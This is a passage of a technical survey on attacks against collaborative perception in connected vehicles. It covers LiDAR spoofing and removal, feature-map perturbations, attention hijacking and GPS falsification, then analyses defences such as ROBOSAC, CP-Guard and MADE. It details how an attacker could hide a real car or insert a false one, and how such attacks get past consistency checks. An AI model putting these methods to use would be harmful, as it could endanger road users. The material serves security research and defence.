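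Making a real car disappear is harder than making a fake one appear. The attacker can replace its own points on the car with points on the road, but the pooled data still contains the honest agents' points on the car. Replacing points worked in 5.3 percent of cases. The attacker can succeed by instead adding points that cover the car with a slightly larger, oddly shaped object that the detector does not recognise as a car.

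Zhang, Jin and colleagues found the shape in advance with a genetic algorithm, which deforms a box at random, keeps the versions that lower the detector's confidence most, and repeats. The same shape works in different scenes, so on the road the attacker only has to scale it to the target. Together with the random choice of crossings, it raised the success rate of removal to 86.7 percent. For the search, the attacker must be able to run the victim's model but does not need to know its weights, while spoofing requires no access to the model.

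### Intermediate fusion: a perturbation in one place

An attacker could run the same false points through its own encoder and send the resulting feature map. This rarely works, because the honest agents' maps show an empty road in the same place. Even with unrealistically dense points, the attack succeeded in at most 43 percent of spoofing attempts and 10 percent of removal attempts.

The attacker therefore optimises the feature map directly with PGD, using an objective that depends only on boxes near the target. For a target region $t$ and candidate boxes $b$ with confidence $p_b$, the attacker minimises

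$$L_{\text{remove}} = -\sum_b \mathrm{IoU}(b,t)\,\log(1-p_b), \qquad L_{\text{spoof}} = -L_{\text{remove}}.$$

The removal formula has the same form as the first line of Tu and colleagues' objective, but it covers one chosen region instead of every real object. Minimising it weakens the detection in that region. To spoof an object, the attacker reverses the sign, which strengthens any weak candidate detections that already overlap the empty spot.

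The objective alone does not limit which parts of the feature map the attacker changes, so the attack can have side effects away from the target. Each cell of the map corresponds to a patch of ground, so the attacker can reduce these effects by changing only the cells within a few metres of the target. Some side effects remain because later layers of the network mix neighbouring cells.

The attacker has time for only one gradient step per frame, and without a prepared starting point, a single step spoofed a car in 21.0 percent of cases. Starting from the feature map of a dense false car raised this to 74.7 percent. The false points do not need to obey sensor geometry here, because the attacker never sends them. Removal needed both this starting point and reuse of the perturbation over consecutive frames. Either technique alone left its success rate at 54 to 58 percent, about the same as with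 neither. The complete attack, which uses both, succeeded in 90.0 percent of cases for spoofing and 93.0 percent for removal. The main results in the same paper give 99.3 percent for removal, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues do not restrict the changes to a small limit $\epsilon$. They only keep every number within the range it takes in ordinary driving, arguing that the individual numbers in a feature map have no obvious meaning that a defender could check. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *From Threat to Trust*, call these perturbations unbounded and say that a check for out-of-range values would defeat them. That criticism seems mistaken, since the attack keeps its values in range. But the changes are still large, and testing many numbers together could reveal them.

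### Preparing one frame ahead

The other agents' data for the current frame arrive too late for the attacker to use, so the attacker prepares both kinds of attack on the previous frame and moves them to fit the current one.

Suppose the LiDAR records ten frames per second and the target car is travelling at 10 metres per second, so the car moves one metre between frames. The attacker computes a perturbation for the car's old position, then shifts it one metre along the car's path when the new frame arrives and sends it. The shift takes almost no time, so the message is not noticeably late. In early fusion, the attacker shifts the false points in the same way and deletes the real points from the same beams.

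Using slightly old data weakens the attack only slightly. Across the two fusion types and two goals, the largest loss was 6.7 percentage points, for spoofing in intermediate fusion, and reusing the perturbation over several frames more than offset this loss. On a computer of the kind installed in test vehicles, preparing the intermediate-fusion attack took 89 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for a system running at 10 frames per second but not for one running at 20. Zhang, Zhang and Mao later brought a related attack below 50 milliseconds by training a small network to replace the gradient calculation.

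### Late fusion: a false box

In late fusion, the attacker adds a box to its list, with any position and confidence it chooses. The ego agent has to accept boxes that only one agent reports, because it collaborates to learn about objects it cannot see. Spoofing worked in 98.7 percent of cases.

In late fusion, removal worked in 0.3 percent of attempts. The attacker can omit a car from its own list but not from anyone else's, so the car stays in the merged result as long as one honest agent detects it. In early and intermediate fusion, the model decides whether a car is present only after combining everyone's data, so one sender's data can cancel the evidence from the others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that FPV-RCNN, which shares features but merges proposed boxes in a second stage, also resisted removal. This supports the explanation.

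The protection is incomplete. If only the malicious agent can see a pedestrian, it can hide the pedestrian by not reporting it, whatever the fusion type. An attacker can also send a confident box that partly overlaps a real one, and the clean-up step will then discard the honest agent's box as a duplicate. The car is still detected, but in the wrong place. The small-shift attacks covered later rely on this effect.

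*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) notes that SAE J3224 and its European counterpart, ETSI's Collective Perception Message, are formats for sharing detected objects. Systems that use these formats would be the easiest to add fake objects to and the hardest to remove real ones from.

### Success rates in simulation

Zhang, Jin and colleagues used the simulated OPV2V data to build 300 spoofing scenarios and 300 removal scenarios. Each lasts ten frames and has three to five connected cars, one of them malicious. The target is always within 30 metres of the victim, where an error is most likely to affect the victim's driving. The intermediate-fusion model uses attention to combine feature maps. In the table, overlap is the IoU between the target region and the best-matching predicted box, averaged over all cases.

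| Fusion | Goal | Success | Overlap with target | Confidence | Change in AP elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Spoofing | 86.0% | 0.55 | 0.38 | −0.4% |
| Early | Removal | 87.3% | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.5% |
| Intermediate | Spoofing | 90.0% | 0.46 | 0.71 | −2.0% |
| Intermediate | Removal | 99.3% | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.9% |
| Late | Spoofing | 98.7% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Late | Removal | 0.3% | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0 |

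As the last column shows, the targeted attacks are hard to notice because they left the rest of the scene almost unchanged, whereas the untargeted attack reduced AP by about 62 percent.

The test for spoofing is lenient because any overlap with the target region counts as a success. Failed attempts have zero overlap, so successful ones must average about 0.64 in early fusion and 0.51 in intermediate fusion. Most false cars were roughly where the attacker wanted them, and a car about to hit one would brake even if the false car were a metre from its intended position. The untargeted attack's average overlap was only 0.01, so most of the boxes counted in its 22 percent success rate barely overlapped the target region.

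In early fusion, the attack works best when the attacker is close to the target and the honest cars are far away, because more of the attacker's beams reach the spot. Distance hardly matters in intermediate fusion, where the attacker can write any number into any cell its map covers. A second attacker raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points in early fusion and 2 in intermediate fusion. Losing a tenth of all messages lowered it by 10 to 20 points, but errors in position and timing had very little effect.

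The team also added pedestrians and cyclists, which OPV2V lacks, to the simulation and retrained the models. The attacks worked on both. Pedestrians, whom collaborative perception is most often supposed to protect, were easier to remove than cars because they reflect few laser points and the model detects them with low confidence even without an attack.

### The Mcity experiments

To test the attacks on real sensor data, Zhang, Jin and colleagues drove three cars equipped with LiDAR, GPS and radio units at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle testing at the University of Michigan. One car played the victim, one the attacker and one an honest participant, with one or two ordinary vehicles around them. The team recorded four spoofing and four removal scenarios, each five seconds long, at junctions and at a parking place where the victim pulls out into traffic, and then applied the attacks to the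 recordings. Early-fusion attacks succeeded in 87 percent of frames for spoofing and 79 percent for removal. Intermediate-fusion attacks succeeded in 92 percent for spoofing and 95 percent for removal.

The team also passed the results to Apollo, Baidu's autonomous driving software, to see how the victim would react. In one scenario, the victim is turning right on a green light while the attacker waits on another road, more than 30 metres away. At that distance, an early-fusion attacker has too few beams to build a false car directly in front of the victim, so it spoofed a moving car whose path would cross the victim's. Apollo stopped to give way, although the false car appeared in only 76 percent of frames. With intermediate fusion, the attacker could put an obstacle directly in front of the victim in 92 percent of frames.

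In the other scenario, the victim pulls out from a parking place as a car approaches from behind. The early-fusion attack hid the approaching car for the first 45 of 50 frames, then failed because the car had moved too far from the attacker. By then it was too late to avoid a crash, and Apollo reported a collision. The intermediate-fusion attack hid the car in 96 percent of frames. The victim's own LiDAR data contained a cluster of points on the approaching car 2.1 seconds before the potential collision, but the false data overrode this evidence.

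The attacks were run on recordings, so no real car stopped or crashed. The experiment shows that the attacks work on real LiDAR data and that a driving program reacts to the result, but eight scenarios designed to be dangerous cannot show how often an attacker would find such an opportunity. Zhang and Mao made the same objection in 2024, adding that nobody had yet refined the attacks to get past existing anomaly detectors. CAD, the detector proposed alongside the attacks, compares the agents' maps of free and occupied space and is covered in its own section below.

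### Capturing the attention weights

Plain averaging gives each of $N$ agents a fixed weight of $1/N$. Attention-based fusion instead calculates the weights from the messages, so a sender can influence its own weight. SOMBRA, a removal attack by Wang, Muller and colleagues, exploits this weakness.

In a typical model, the ego agent compares its own numbers in a cell with those of each agent $j$. If a cell holds $C$ numbers, the score $s_j$ and the weight $\alpha_j$ are

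$$s_j = \frac{F_{\text{ego}}\cdot F_j}{\sqrt{C}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The dot product is large when two agents' numbers point the same way, so messages that fit the ego agent's own view get more weight. An attacker can raise its score by pushing each of its numbers in the direction of the ego agent's number, which it knows approximately from the ego agent's last message. If all agents start with equal scores and the attacker raises its own by $\Delta$, its weight becomes

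$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+N-1}.$$

With five agents, $\Delta = 3$ raises the attacker's weight from 0.20 to 0.83. With fifty agents, the same change gives a weight of only 0.29, but $\Delta = 6$ gives 0.89. Because the attacker's weight grows exponentially with $\Delta$, having many honest agents offers much less protection than it does under averaging. Wang, Muller and colleagues present the formula as an upper limit, but it is guaranteed to be one only if every honest agent starts with a score at least as high as the attacker's.

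A high weight helps the attacker only if its message also hides the target, so SOMBRA jointly optimises the attacker's average weight and the predicted probability that the target's cells are empty. Unlike the objective by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, the second quantity does not depend on an existing box. This helps when the attacker cannot reproduce the ego agent's output. SOMBRA assumes this limitation because its attacker receives messages from the victim but not from the honest agents, which may be out of radio range.

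The next table compares SOMBRA with the objective used in earlier removal attacks. The comparison uses OPV2V and covers targets within the victim's own view. An attack counted as successful if no box overlapped the target and the frame contained at most two false boxes.

| Model | AP@0.5 without attack | Earlier objective: success / AP@0.5 | SOMBRA: success / AP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.91 | 15.3% / 0.28 | 99.6% / 0.90 |
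| CoAlign | 0.91 | 1.1% / 0.05 | 99.1% / 0.89 |
| Where2comm | 0.91 | 2.6% / 0.11 | 78.2% / 0.20 |
| V2VAM | 0.93 | 99.8% / 0.01 | 97.4% / 0.81 |

SOMBRA did about equally well on targets outside the victim's view. On three of the four models, it removed the target and left most other detections intact. On the fourth, Where2comm, it removed most of the other detections, so the attack was hardly targeted.

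The gap between the two methods comes partly from the scoring. The earlier objective produced many false boxes, and a frame with more than two counted as a failure even if the target had vanished. Wang, Muller and colleagues also used only the objective, without the restriction to cells near the target. The complete attack by Zhang, Jin and colleagues removed 99.3 percent of targets from an attention-based model, under a rule that ignored false boxes elsewhere. SOMBRA's real advantage is that it needs less information and smaller changes. The size of these changes is not entirely clear, because the paper uses $\epsilon$ for both the size of one step and the limit on the total change, and the attack takes ten steps.

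Wang, Muller and colleagues also simulated a traffic jam with 50 connected cars and tried to remove every object at once. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker captured more than 90 percent of the victim's attention, compared with the 2 percent an equal split would give it. CoAlign and V2VAM lost every detection. Without an attack, V2VAM had been the most accurate model in the jam, missing only 1.8 percent of objects. It adds a maximum over all agents to the fused map, which preserves a strong signal from any single car, honest or malicious.

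In a further test, perturbations prepared on AttFusion, CoAlign or V2VAM removed over 99 percent of objects from each of the other models. This is hard to reconcile with Tu and colleagues' finding that perturbations almost never transfer between separately trained networks. Wang, Muller and colleagues attribute the difference to the attention mechanism the models share. That may be right, but the test covered only mass removal, which does not require the attacker to affect one precise place, so it doesn't show that an attacker without the victim's model could remove a single chosen car.

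All of these results come from simulated data with one attacker. The same paper proposes a defence, LUCIA, which gives less weight to messages that differ too much from the others. It belongs with the statistical tests in a later section.

### Falsifying the sender's position

An attacker can also leave the feature map unchanged and falsify the position that the system uses to align it. If a car reports that it is one metre to the left of its true position, everything it has detected also shifts one metre to the left, and a parked car that two agents can see appears as two overlapping cars or a single smeared one.

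Li, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for the most harmful errors that would still pass as ordinary GPS inaccuracy in *AdvGPS*. They limited the position error to 1.118 metres in each horizontal direction and 1.395 metres in height, and the angle error to 0.141 degrees, based on average errors in a study of real GPS equipment. Within these limits, they used gradient steps to maximise how far the points move, how much the features change and how badly a substitute model detects objects, so the attack does not need the victim's own model.

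On five fusion models, the attack reduced AP@0.5 from between 0.90 and 0.93 to between 0.30 and 0.50. A car without any collaboration scored 0.557, so the victim would have done better alone. Random errors within the same limits reduced AP to between 0.54 and 0.67, roughly 60 to 70 percent of the damage. The optimised errors lowered AP by another 15 to 24 points, so Wang, Muller and colleagues understate the attack when they dismiss it as only marginally worse than random noise.

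Nearly all the damage comes from falsifying horizontal position. At 100 metres, a heading error of 0.141 degrees moves an object by only 25 centimetres, and falsifying the angles did no more harm than the comparison attack on the same angles. Falsifying a single horizontal coordinate reduced AP on V2X-ViT to 0.396, lower than the 0.434 from falsifying all six values. An attacker able to change all six could have changed only that coordinate, so the six-value search evidently missed the worst case.

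AdvGPS differs from the other attacks in this section in two ways. It falsifies the positions of the neighbouring cars in general, whereas a malicious agent can falsify only its own, so a single attacker would probably do less damage in a larger group. It also cannot target a chosen object, because a false position shifts everything its sender reports. Whether the errors would be noticed depends on the positioning equipment. Zhang, Jin and colleagues cite an accuracy of better than 0.1 metres for current vehicle positioning, and an error of more than a metre would stand out in a fleet that precise.

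## Searching for a group of senders that agrees with the ego agent

The ego agent can check for falsified messages without seeing the honest versions by running its detector twice, once on its own feature map and once with other agents' maps fused in. If cars that it detects clearly on its own vanish after fusion, at least one of the messages is probably malicious. In a defence called consensus sampling, the ego agent fuses its map with those of a random subset of senders, compares the resulting detections with what it detects alone, and keeps the subset if the two agree.

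Li and colleagues introduced the method as ROBOSAC. It adapts RANSAC (random sample consensus), a 1981 algorithm that fits a model to data with outliers by trying small random samples until one contains no outliers. ROBOSAC works with an existing perception model and, unlike adversarial training, needs no examples of attacks.

### Drawing random subsets

The ego agent first chooses how many senders it wants to use, $s$, and how many draws it can afford, $N$. In each frame it then goes through these steps:

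1. It decodes its own feature map without any messages, which gives a reference set of boxes.
2. It picks $s$ senders at random, fuses their maps with its own and decodes the result.
3. It pairs up the boxes in the two sets as well as possible and calculates how far they differ, using the IoU of the pairs.
4. If the difference is within a threshold, it accepts the fused result. Otherwise it returns to step 2.
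5. If all $N$ draws fail, it uses its own boxes.

The number of draws depends on the share of senders that are malicious, $\eta$. Li and colleagues assume that each chosen sender is honest with probability $1-\eta$, so a draw is clean with probability $(1-\eta)^s$. To find at least one clean draw with probability $p$, the ego agent needs

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left[1-(1-\eta)^s\right]} \right\rceil$$

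draws. The same relation gives the largest $s$ for a fixed budget.

Suppose there are five senders, two of them malicious, and the ego agent randomly draws two to use. Three of the ten possible pairs contain only honest senders, so each draw has a 3/10 chance of finding an honest pair. The chance that every draw has failed is 0.7 after one draw, 0.17 after five and just under 0.01 after 13. The ego agent therefore needs 13 independent draws to be 99 percent confident of finding an honest pair, although it takes 3.3 draws on average.

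The published formula gives 11 draws for this case because it treats the two choices as independent, with a clean probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The actual probability is 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3, because once the ego agent has picked one honest sender, only two of the remaining four are honest. This makes little difference for pairs, where 11 draws still succeed 98 percent of the time, but it matters more for subsets of three. Only one of the ten possible triples is clean, and the 19 draws from the formula succeed 86 percent of the time, the rate Li and colleagues measured in this setting. Reaching 99 percent would take 44 draws.

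Random drawing also wastes tests in a group this small. An ego agent that never repeated a pair would find a clean one by the eighth draw, because only seven pairs contain a malicious sender. Testing senders one at a time would classify all five in five tests. Li and colleagues reject one-by-one testing because it doesn't scale to large groups, but their experiments have only five senders. Zhao and colleagues, who test senders individually, report recovering about 22 points more AP than the previous best defence.

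### What ROBOSAC achieves, and how long it takes

The next table gives ROBOSAC's results on Li and colleagues' six-vehicle V2X-Sim scene, with one malicious sender out of five and subsets of three.

| | Frames with a clean subset in time | AP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest senders, chosen by an oracle | – | 78.0 |
| ROBOSAC, up to 7 draws | 100% | 77.3 |
| ROBOSAC, up to 5 draws | 96% | 76.6 |
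| ROBOSAC, up to 3 draws | 77% | 74.8 |
| ROBOSAC, 1 draw | 45% | 69.8 |
| Ego agent alone | – | 63.5 |
| All senders, no defence | – | 39.7 |

If the search fails, the ego agent loses only the benefit of collaboration, so even a single draw is better than driving alone. ROBOSAC also held up when the attack changed, with an AP@0.5 of 77.9 under PGD and 74.5 under C&W, against which adversarial training had failed.

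Each draw requires another run of the model. On a desktop graphics card, the ego agent's own detection took 17 milliseconds and each fused detection took 27. V2X-Sim has five frames per second, which leaves time for about seven draws per frame. Ten frames per second would leave time for three, which in the example above would include a clean pair only 66 percent of the time.

If the same vehicles stay together, the ego agent can stop testing once it has found a clean subset. This raised the speed from 14.2 to 36.8 frames per second, but a malicious agent could exploit it by sending honest data until the testing stops. In a second shortcut, the ego agent compares the fused result with the previous frame's output instead of running its own detection separately. This raised the speed to 19.2 frames per second but lowered the success rate from 98 to 85 percent.

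### When the share of attackers is unknown

The formula needs a value for $\eta$, which a car arriving at a junction does not have. Li and colleagues estimate it by having the ego agent first fuse the messages from all five senders. If the result disagrees with its own view, the ego agent tries subsets of four, then three, two and one. Finding three senders that agree with it does not prove that the other two are malicious, because the ego agent may have missed the one clean group of four. It therefore keeps trying larger subsets until it has made the number of draws that the formula gives for them.

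The estimates of the share of malicious senders were accurate to within 0.02 on average, but they took 20.5 draws with two malicious senders and 77 with five. At five draws per frame, 77 draws take 16 frames, or about three seconds in V2X-Sim. The share must stay constant during that time, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. ROBOSAC can estimate the share itself, so later papers overstate the problem when they say, as they often do, that it must be known in advance. Still, cars may well join and leave the group faster than the ego agent can finish its estimate.

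### Splitting the group in half

*CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the random draws with probability-agnostic sample consensus (PASAC), which needs no estimate of the share of malicious senders. The ego agent splits the senders in half and tests each half against its own view. It accepts every member of a half that agrees and splits any half that disagrees, continuing until it has isolated the malicious senders or found as many honest ones as it wants.

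In an example with five senders, A to E, A and D are malicious. The ego agent tests {A, B} and {C, D, E}, and both fail. It splits the first group and finds that A fails and B passes. It splits the second into {C}, which passes, and {D, E}, which fails, and then tests D and E separately. This takes eight tests, and the average over all possible pairs of malicious senders is 6.6.

The next table gives the number of tests for five senders. The ROBOSAC figures are for a search for all the honest senders at once.

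| Malicious senders | ROBOSAC: average / maximum | PASAC: average / maximum | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.89 / 19 | 4.79 / 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 10.36 / 39 | 6.60 / 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 8.29 / 46 | 7.59 / 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.73 / 17 | 8.00 / 8 | 5 |

PASAC is much more predictable than ROBOSAC, which matters when every frame has a deadline. But with two or more malicious senders, it can need more tests than checking senders one by one, which Hu and colleagues call inefficient. Splitting the group saves the most tests when the group is large and has few attackers. With one malicious sender among 100, PASAC takes at most 14 tests, but with ten it can take up to 90, which removes most of the saving.

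Large groups also make each test less reliable. When the ego agent averages its own map with those from 50 senders, a malicious map has a weight of 1/51, and its effect may be too small to fail the test. PASAC would then accept all 50 senders. The attacker could do more damage later if the ego agent fused the malicious map with fewer others.

### How CP-Guard scores disagreement

CP-Guard was built for segmentation, in which the network labels every cell of the map from above as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, instead of drawing boxes. Let $p_{i,c}$ be the probability of class $c$ in cell $i$ when the ego agent works alone, and $q_{i,c}$ the probability after fusion. The collaborative consistency loss is

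$$S = \frac{\sum_c w_c \sum_i p_{i,c}\,q_{i,c}}{\sum_c w_c \sum_i (p_{i,c}+q_{i,c})}.$$

Despite its name, it measures agreement, so a high value means that the group looks honest. If the ego agent and the fused map each label 100 cells as vehicle, and 80 of those cells are the same, then $S$ for that class is 80/200 = 0.4. Hu and colleagues write that $S$ approaches 1 for similar maps, but the formula cannot exceed 0.5. Their pseudo-code also reverses the inequality in the step for a single sender, so a program that followed it literally would admit the senders that disagree.

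The CP-Guard experiments used V2X-Sim and measured mean IoU over seven classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model scored 40.45 with only honest senders, and the ego agent alone scored 37.09. The PGD attack reduced the undefended model to 14.34, and CP-Guard brought it back to 39.34. Under the C&W attack, the model with CP-Guard scored 37.95. Both defended scores were higher than the ego agent's score alone, but under C&W CP-Guard kept only about a quarter of the benefit of collaborating. For pedestrians, the score under PGD with CP-Guard was 20.48, slightly below the 21.21 of the ego agent alone.

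The result depends heavily on the threshold for $S$, and the best value was 0.08. At 0.02, the test accepted the attacker and the score fell to 25.97. At 0.15, the score was 37.52, close to that of the ego agent alone, because the test was rejecting honest senders too.

### What CP-uniGuard adds

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-uniGuard*, keep PASAC and the segmentation score, and add a score for object detection and a threshold that adjusts itself. The detection score takes each box that the ego agent detects alone and pairs it with a box of the same class in the fused result. For a box with confidence $p$ before fusion and $p'$ after it, the penalty is

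$$\ell = \frac{\max(p-p',\,0)+\phi\,(1-\mathrm{IoU})}{1+\phi},$$

where $\phi$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The score is 1 minus the average penalty. With $\phi = 1$, a car whose confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and whose box overlaps the old one with an IoU of 0.8 has a penalty of 0.25. If the car disappears, the penalty is 0.95. A rise in confidence costs nothing. The formula closely follows one that Zhao and colleagues had used to test individual senders.

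Detection accuracy depends heavily on the choice of score. When Hu and colleagues replaced their score with a plain IoU loss, AP@0.5 fell from 80.4 to 66.5, barely above the 64.1 that the ego agent achieves alone.

To set the threshold, the ego agent keeps recent scores from the groups it accepted and the groups it rejected. It takes a value near the highest accepted score and one near the lowest rejected score, and gradually moves the threshold towards their midpoint. In the experiments, the threshold settled at around 0.4 regardless of its starting value. AP@0.5 was between 79.3 and 80.2 for starting values from 0.001 to 0.5, but dropped to 76.7 for a starting value of 0.8.

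Hu and colleagues also claim to guarantee that the threshold keeps false alarms below a chosen rate, but they confuse the upper and lower ends of the honest scores in their proof. Suppose honest scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, and malicious ones between 0 and 0.3. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.4 would separate them perfectly. With a target of 5 percent false alarms, the rule gives a threshold of about 0.49 and rejects 15 percent of honest groups. The rule also updates the threshold only when both lists contain enough scores, and without an attacker, the second list can fill only with false alarms.

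The claim about PASAC's reliability has a similar problem. Hu and colleagues bound the probability of an error by $(\alpha+\beta)\,m\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the error rates of one test, $m$ is the number of malicious agents and $n$ is the size of the group. They say this stays below about 2 percent for ten malicious agents out of 100 if $\alpha+\beta$ is below 0.01, but the formula gives 0.01 × 10 × 7, or 70 percent.

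The measured results are better than the theory. On V2X-Sim, CP-uniGuard reached an AP@0.5 of 80.4 under PGD and 80.2 under C&W, against 77.9 and 74.5 for ROBOSAC. Much of the gap under PGD arises because ROBOSAC was searching for only three honest senders, whereas CP-uniGuard could keep all four. Even an oracle with three honest senders scored only about 78.

Hu and colleagues also tested CP-uniGuard on DAIR-V2X, which was recorded on real roads. Under attack, CP-uniGuard scored 58.31, ROBOSAC 42.19 and an undefended model 36.55. The result without an attack was 59.43. The roadside unit is the only sender, so there is no group to search, and the experiment tests the score and the threshold but not PASAC. After correctly rejecting the roadside unit's message, the car has only its own data, but Hu and colleagues don't report how well it does alone. It is therefore unclear how much, if at all,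 the roadside unit contributed to the 58.31.

The framework's description mentions drones and robots, but the experiments cover only road traffic. The search is also slow. Finding the malicious agent in a group of five took 1.71 seconds with PASAC, 1.62 with ROBOSAC and 1.55 with one-by-one testing. A car driving at 10 metres per second covers about 17 metres in the time PASAC takes.

### When honest information looks like conflict

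All three detectors use the ego agent's view as the reference, even though that view has blind spots. When an honest car reports the pedestrian behind the delivery truck, the fused result differs from what the ego agent detects alone. A comparison that treats every difference as suspicious would reject the most useful messages.

This weakness is severe in CP-Guard's segmentation score. The weight $w_c$ is the inverse square of a class's total probability, so rare classes have a large influence. Suppose the two maps agree on 10,000 cells of road, and the fused map adds a pedestrian covering 10 cells that the ego agent cannot see. With yes-or-no labels, the pedestrian lowers $S$ from 0.5 to 0.00025, far below the threshold of 0.08. The drop is less extreme with real networks because they give every cell a small probability for every class.

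The detection score in CP-uniGuard avoids the problem because it checks only boxes that the ego agent already had. It therefore adds no penalty for a newly reported object, whether or not the object exists. An attacker can also hide an object that only other agents see, because the ego agent has no box there to check. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that several attackers could evade the check by reporting the same false object in the ego agent's blind spot. The formula suggests that one attacker would be enough if its message left the ego agent's own boxes intact.

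Li and colleagues answer that attacks change the output far more than honest messages do, so a lenient threshold can separate the two. The evidence supports this for untargeted attacks. The success rates they report are close to those expected from a test that never rejects an honest group, and AP varied by less than two points when they moved the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. They add that a future attack with a subtle effect on the output could get past ROBOSAC, but they knew of none.

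Zhang, Jin and colleagues published targeted attacks of this kind later the same year. Suppose the ego agent detects ten cars and each box has an IoU of 0.8 with its matching box in the fused result. If the attacker hides one car, the average IoU falls to 0.72. If the minimum average is 0.3, the attacker could hide six of the ten cars and still pass.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, which proposes a rival detector, tested ROBOSAC with this minimum on OPV2V scenes with three to five agents. When the attacker targeted one to three objects, ROBOSAC rejected it in only 1.6 to 5.7 percent of cases. ROBOSAC got no credit if its first draw happened to leave out the attacker and passed, so with these group sizes even a perfect comparison would have scored only about 60 percent. But ROBOSAC rejected honest senders almost as often as attackers, in 1.6 to 4.0 percent of cases, so its decisions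 had almost nothing to do with who was malicious. A stricter threshold would catch more attackers but also reject more honest senders.

The ego agent's own view, which serves as the reference, can also be wrong. If dirt or damage blocks its LiDAR, honest messages will disagree with what it sees, and it may exclude the agents it most needs. Hu and colleagues propose monitoring sensor health and comparing LiDAR with cameras before blaming other agents. For false objects in blind spots, they suggest checking whether the object moves plausibly over several frames. They have not tested either idea, and an attacker that persists over several frames could give its false car a plausible path.

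Asking other agents instead of relying on the ego agent's view helps only if honest agents can see the disputed spot. As *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* points out, if none can, the ego agent cannot check the report independently. If exactly one can, its report and the attacker's may look equally credible.

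## Testing each sender's message statistically

ROBOSAC and CP-Guard both need a threshold for how far the fused result may differ from what the ego agent detects alone. The right value depends on how much honest messages normally change the result, which an ego agent can measure in advance. MADE, a detector by Zhao and colleagues, builds on this idea. It tests each sender separately by calculating how often honest senders in stored data caused a disagreement at least as large as that sender's.

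### Two measures of disagreement

The ego agent first decodes its own feature map alone. Then, for each sender, it fuses only that sender's map with its own and decodes the result. Under plain averaging, the tested message has a weight of one half regardless of the group's size, so other senders can't dilute it as they can when CP-Guard tests a whole group at once. Testing this way requires one extra fusion and decoding per sender.

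The first measure, the match loss, compares boxes. MADE pairs each box that the ego agent detects alone with a box of the same class in the fused result, choosing the pairing with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for a pair is the one that CP-uniGuard later adapted, with $p$ and $p'$ again the confidence before and after fusion:

$$\ell_{\text{box}} = \max(p-p',\,0) + \phi\,(1-\mathrm{IoU}).$$

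The match loss is the average penalty over the ego agent's boxes in each class, summed over the classes. Suppose the ego agent detects ten cars, and an honest sender's message leaves the confidence scores unchanged but shifts each box slightly, to an IoU of 0.8 with the original. With $\phi = 1$, the match loss is 0.2. If a sender also hides one car that had a confidence of 0.9, the penalty for that car is 1.9 and the match loss rises to 0.37. Whether 0.37 is suspicious depends on how often honest senders cause a loss that high.

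The match loss has the same gap as CP-uniGuard's score, since a false car on an empty road adds nothing to it. The experiments don't test this gap, because the attack that Zhao and colleagues used only hides objects. It hides them mainly by lowering the model's confidence, which the first term of the penalty measures. When they made the second term almost irrelevant by setting $\phi$ to 0.01, the match loss on its own worked slightly better than with the default of 1. When they set $\phi$ to 100, so that only the position of the boxes mattered, AP@0.5 under attack fell by 3 to 4 points.

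For the second measure, the reconstruction loss, the ego agent subtracts its feature map before fusion from its map after fusion with the sender. The difference $R$ is the change the sender caused. An autoencoder $A$, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, then reconstructs $R$. Because it has trained only on changes caused by honest senders, it rebuilds familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The loss is the size of the error, $\lVert R - A(R)\rVert$. It covers the whole map, so in principle it can also rise when a sender adds a false object.

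Neither measure requires examples of attacks. Both require honest data, which the ego agent has to collect on earlier drives.

### From losses to p-values

A loss of 0.37 means little by itself, so MADE converts each loss into a conformal p-value, which ranks it among stored losses from honest pairs of agents. If the ego agent has $n$ stored losses $L_1,\dots,L_n$ and the new sender's loss is $L$, then

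$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{k : L_k \ge L\}}{1+n}.$$

On V2X-Sim, Zhao and colleagues stored 2,800 match losses. If 27 of them are at least as large as the new one, the p-value is 28/2,801, or 0.01, so an honest sender would cause a loss this large about one time in a hundred. The method works for any distribution of losses because it uses only their order.

Each sender now has two p-values, one for each measure. Flagging every sender with at least one p-value below 0.05 would allow more than 5 percent false alarms, since an honest sender would have two chances to fail. MADE combines the tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, which sorts $m$ p-values and compares the $k$-th smallest with $k\alpha/m$. MADE has two p-values per sender. If $p_{\text{low}}$ is the smaller and $p_{\text{high}}$ the larger, it flags the sender when

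$$p_{\text{low}} \le \alpha/2 \;\text{ or }\; p_{\text{high}} \le \alpha.$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, one p-value must be at most 0.025 or both must be at most 0.05:

| p-values | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.20 | flagged | 0.01 is below 0.025, so one test is enough |
| 0.04 and 0.04 | flagged | neither is below 0.025, but both are below 0.05 |
| 0.03 and 0.20 | passes | 0.03 is above 0.025, and 0.20 is above 0.05 |

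In the middle case, this rule works better than halving the limit for each test, because two moderately unusual results together count as evidence even though neither would be enough alone.

### What the error guarantee assumes

The rule is meant to keep the chance of flagging an honest sender at or below $\alpha$. A single test meets this limit if the new honest loss is equally likely to take any place among the stored ones, because it then has a 5 percent chance of landing in the top 5 percent. The combined rule keeps the same limit if the two tests are independent or their results tend to rise and fall together, as two measures of one message probably do. Under the worst form of dependence, the limit is 7.5 percent.

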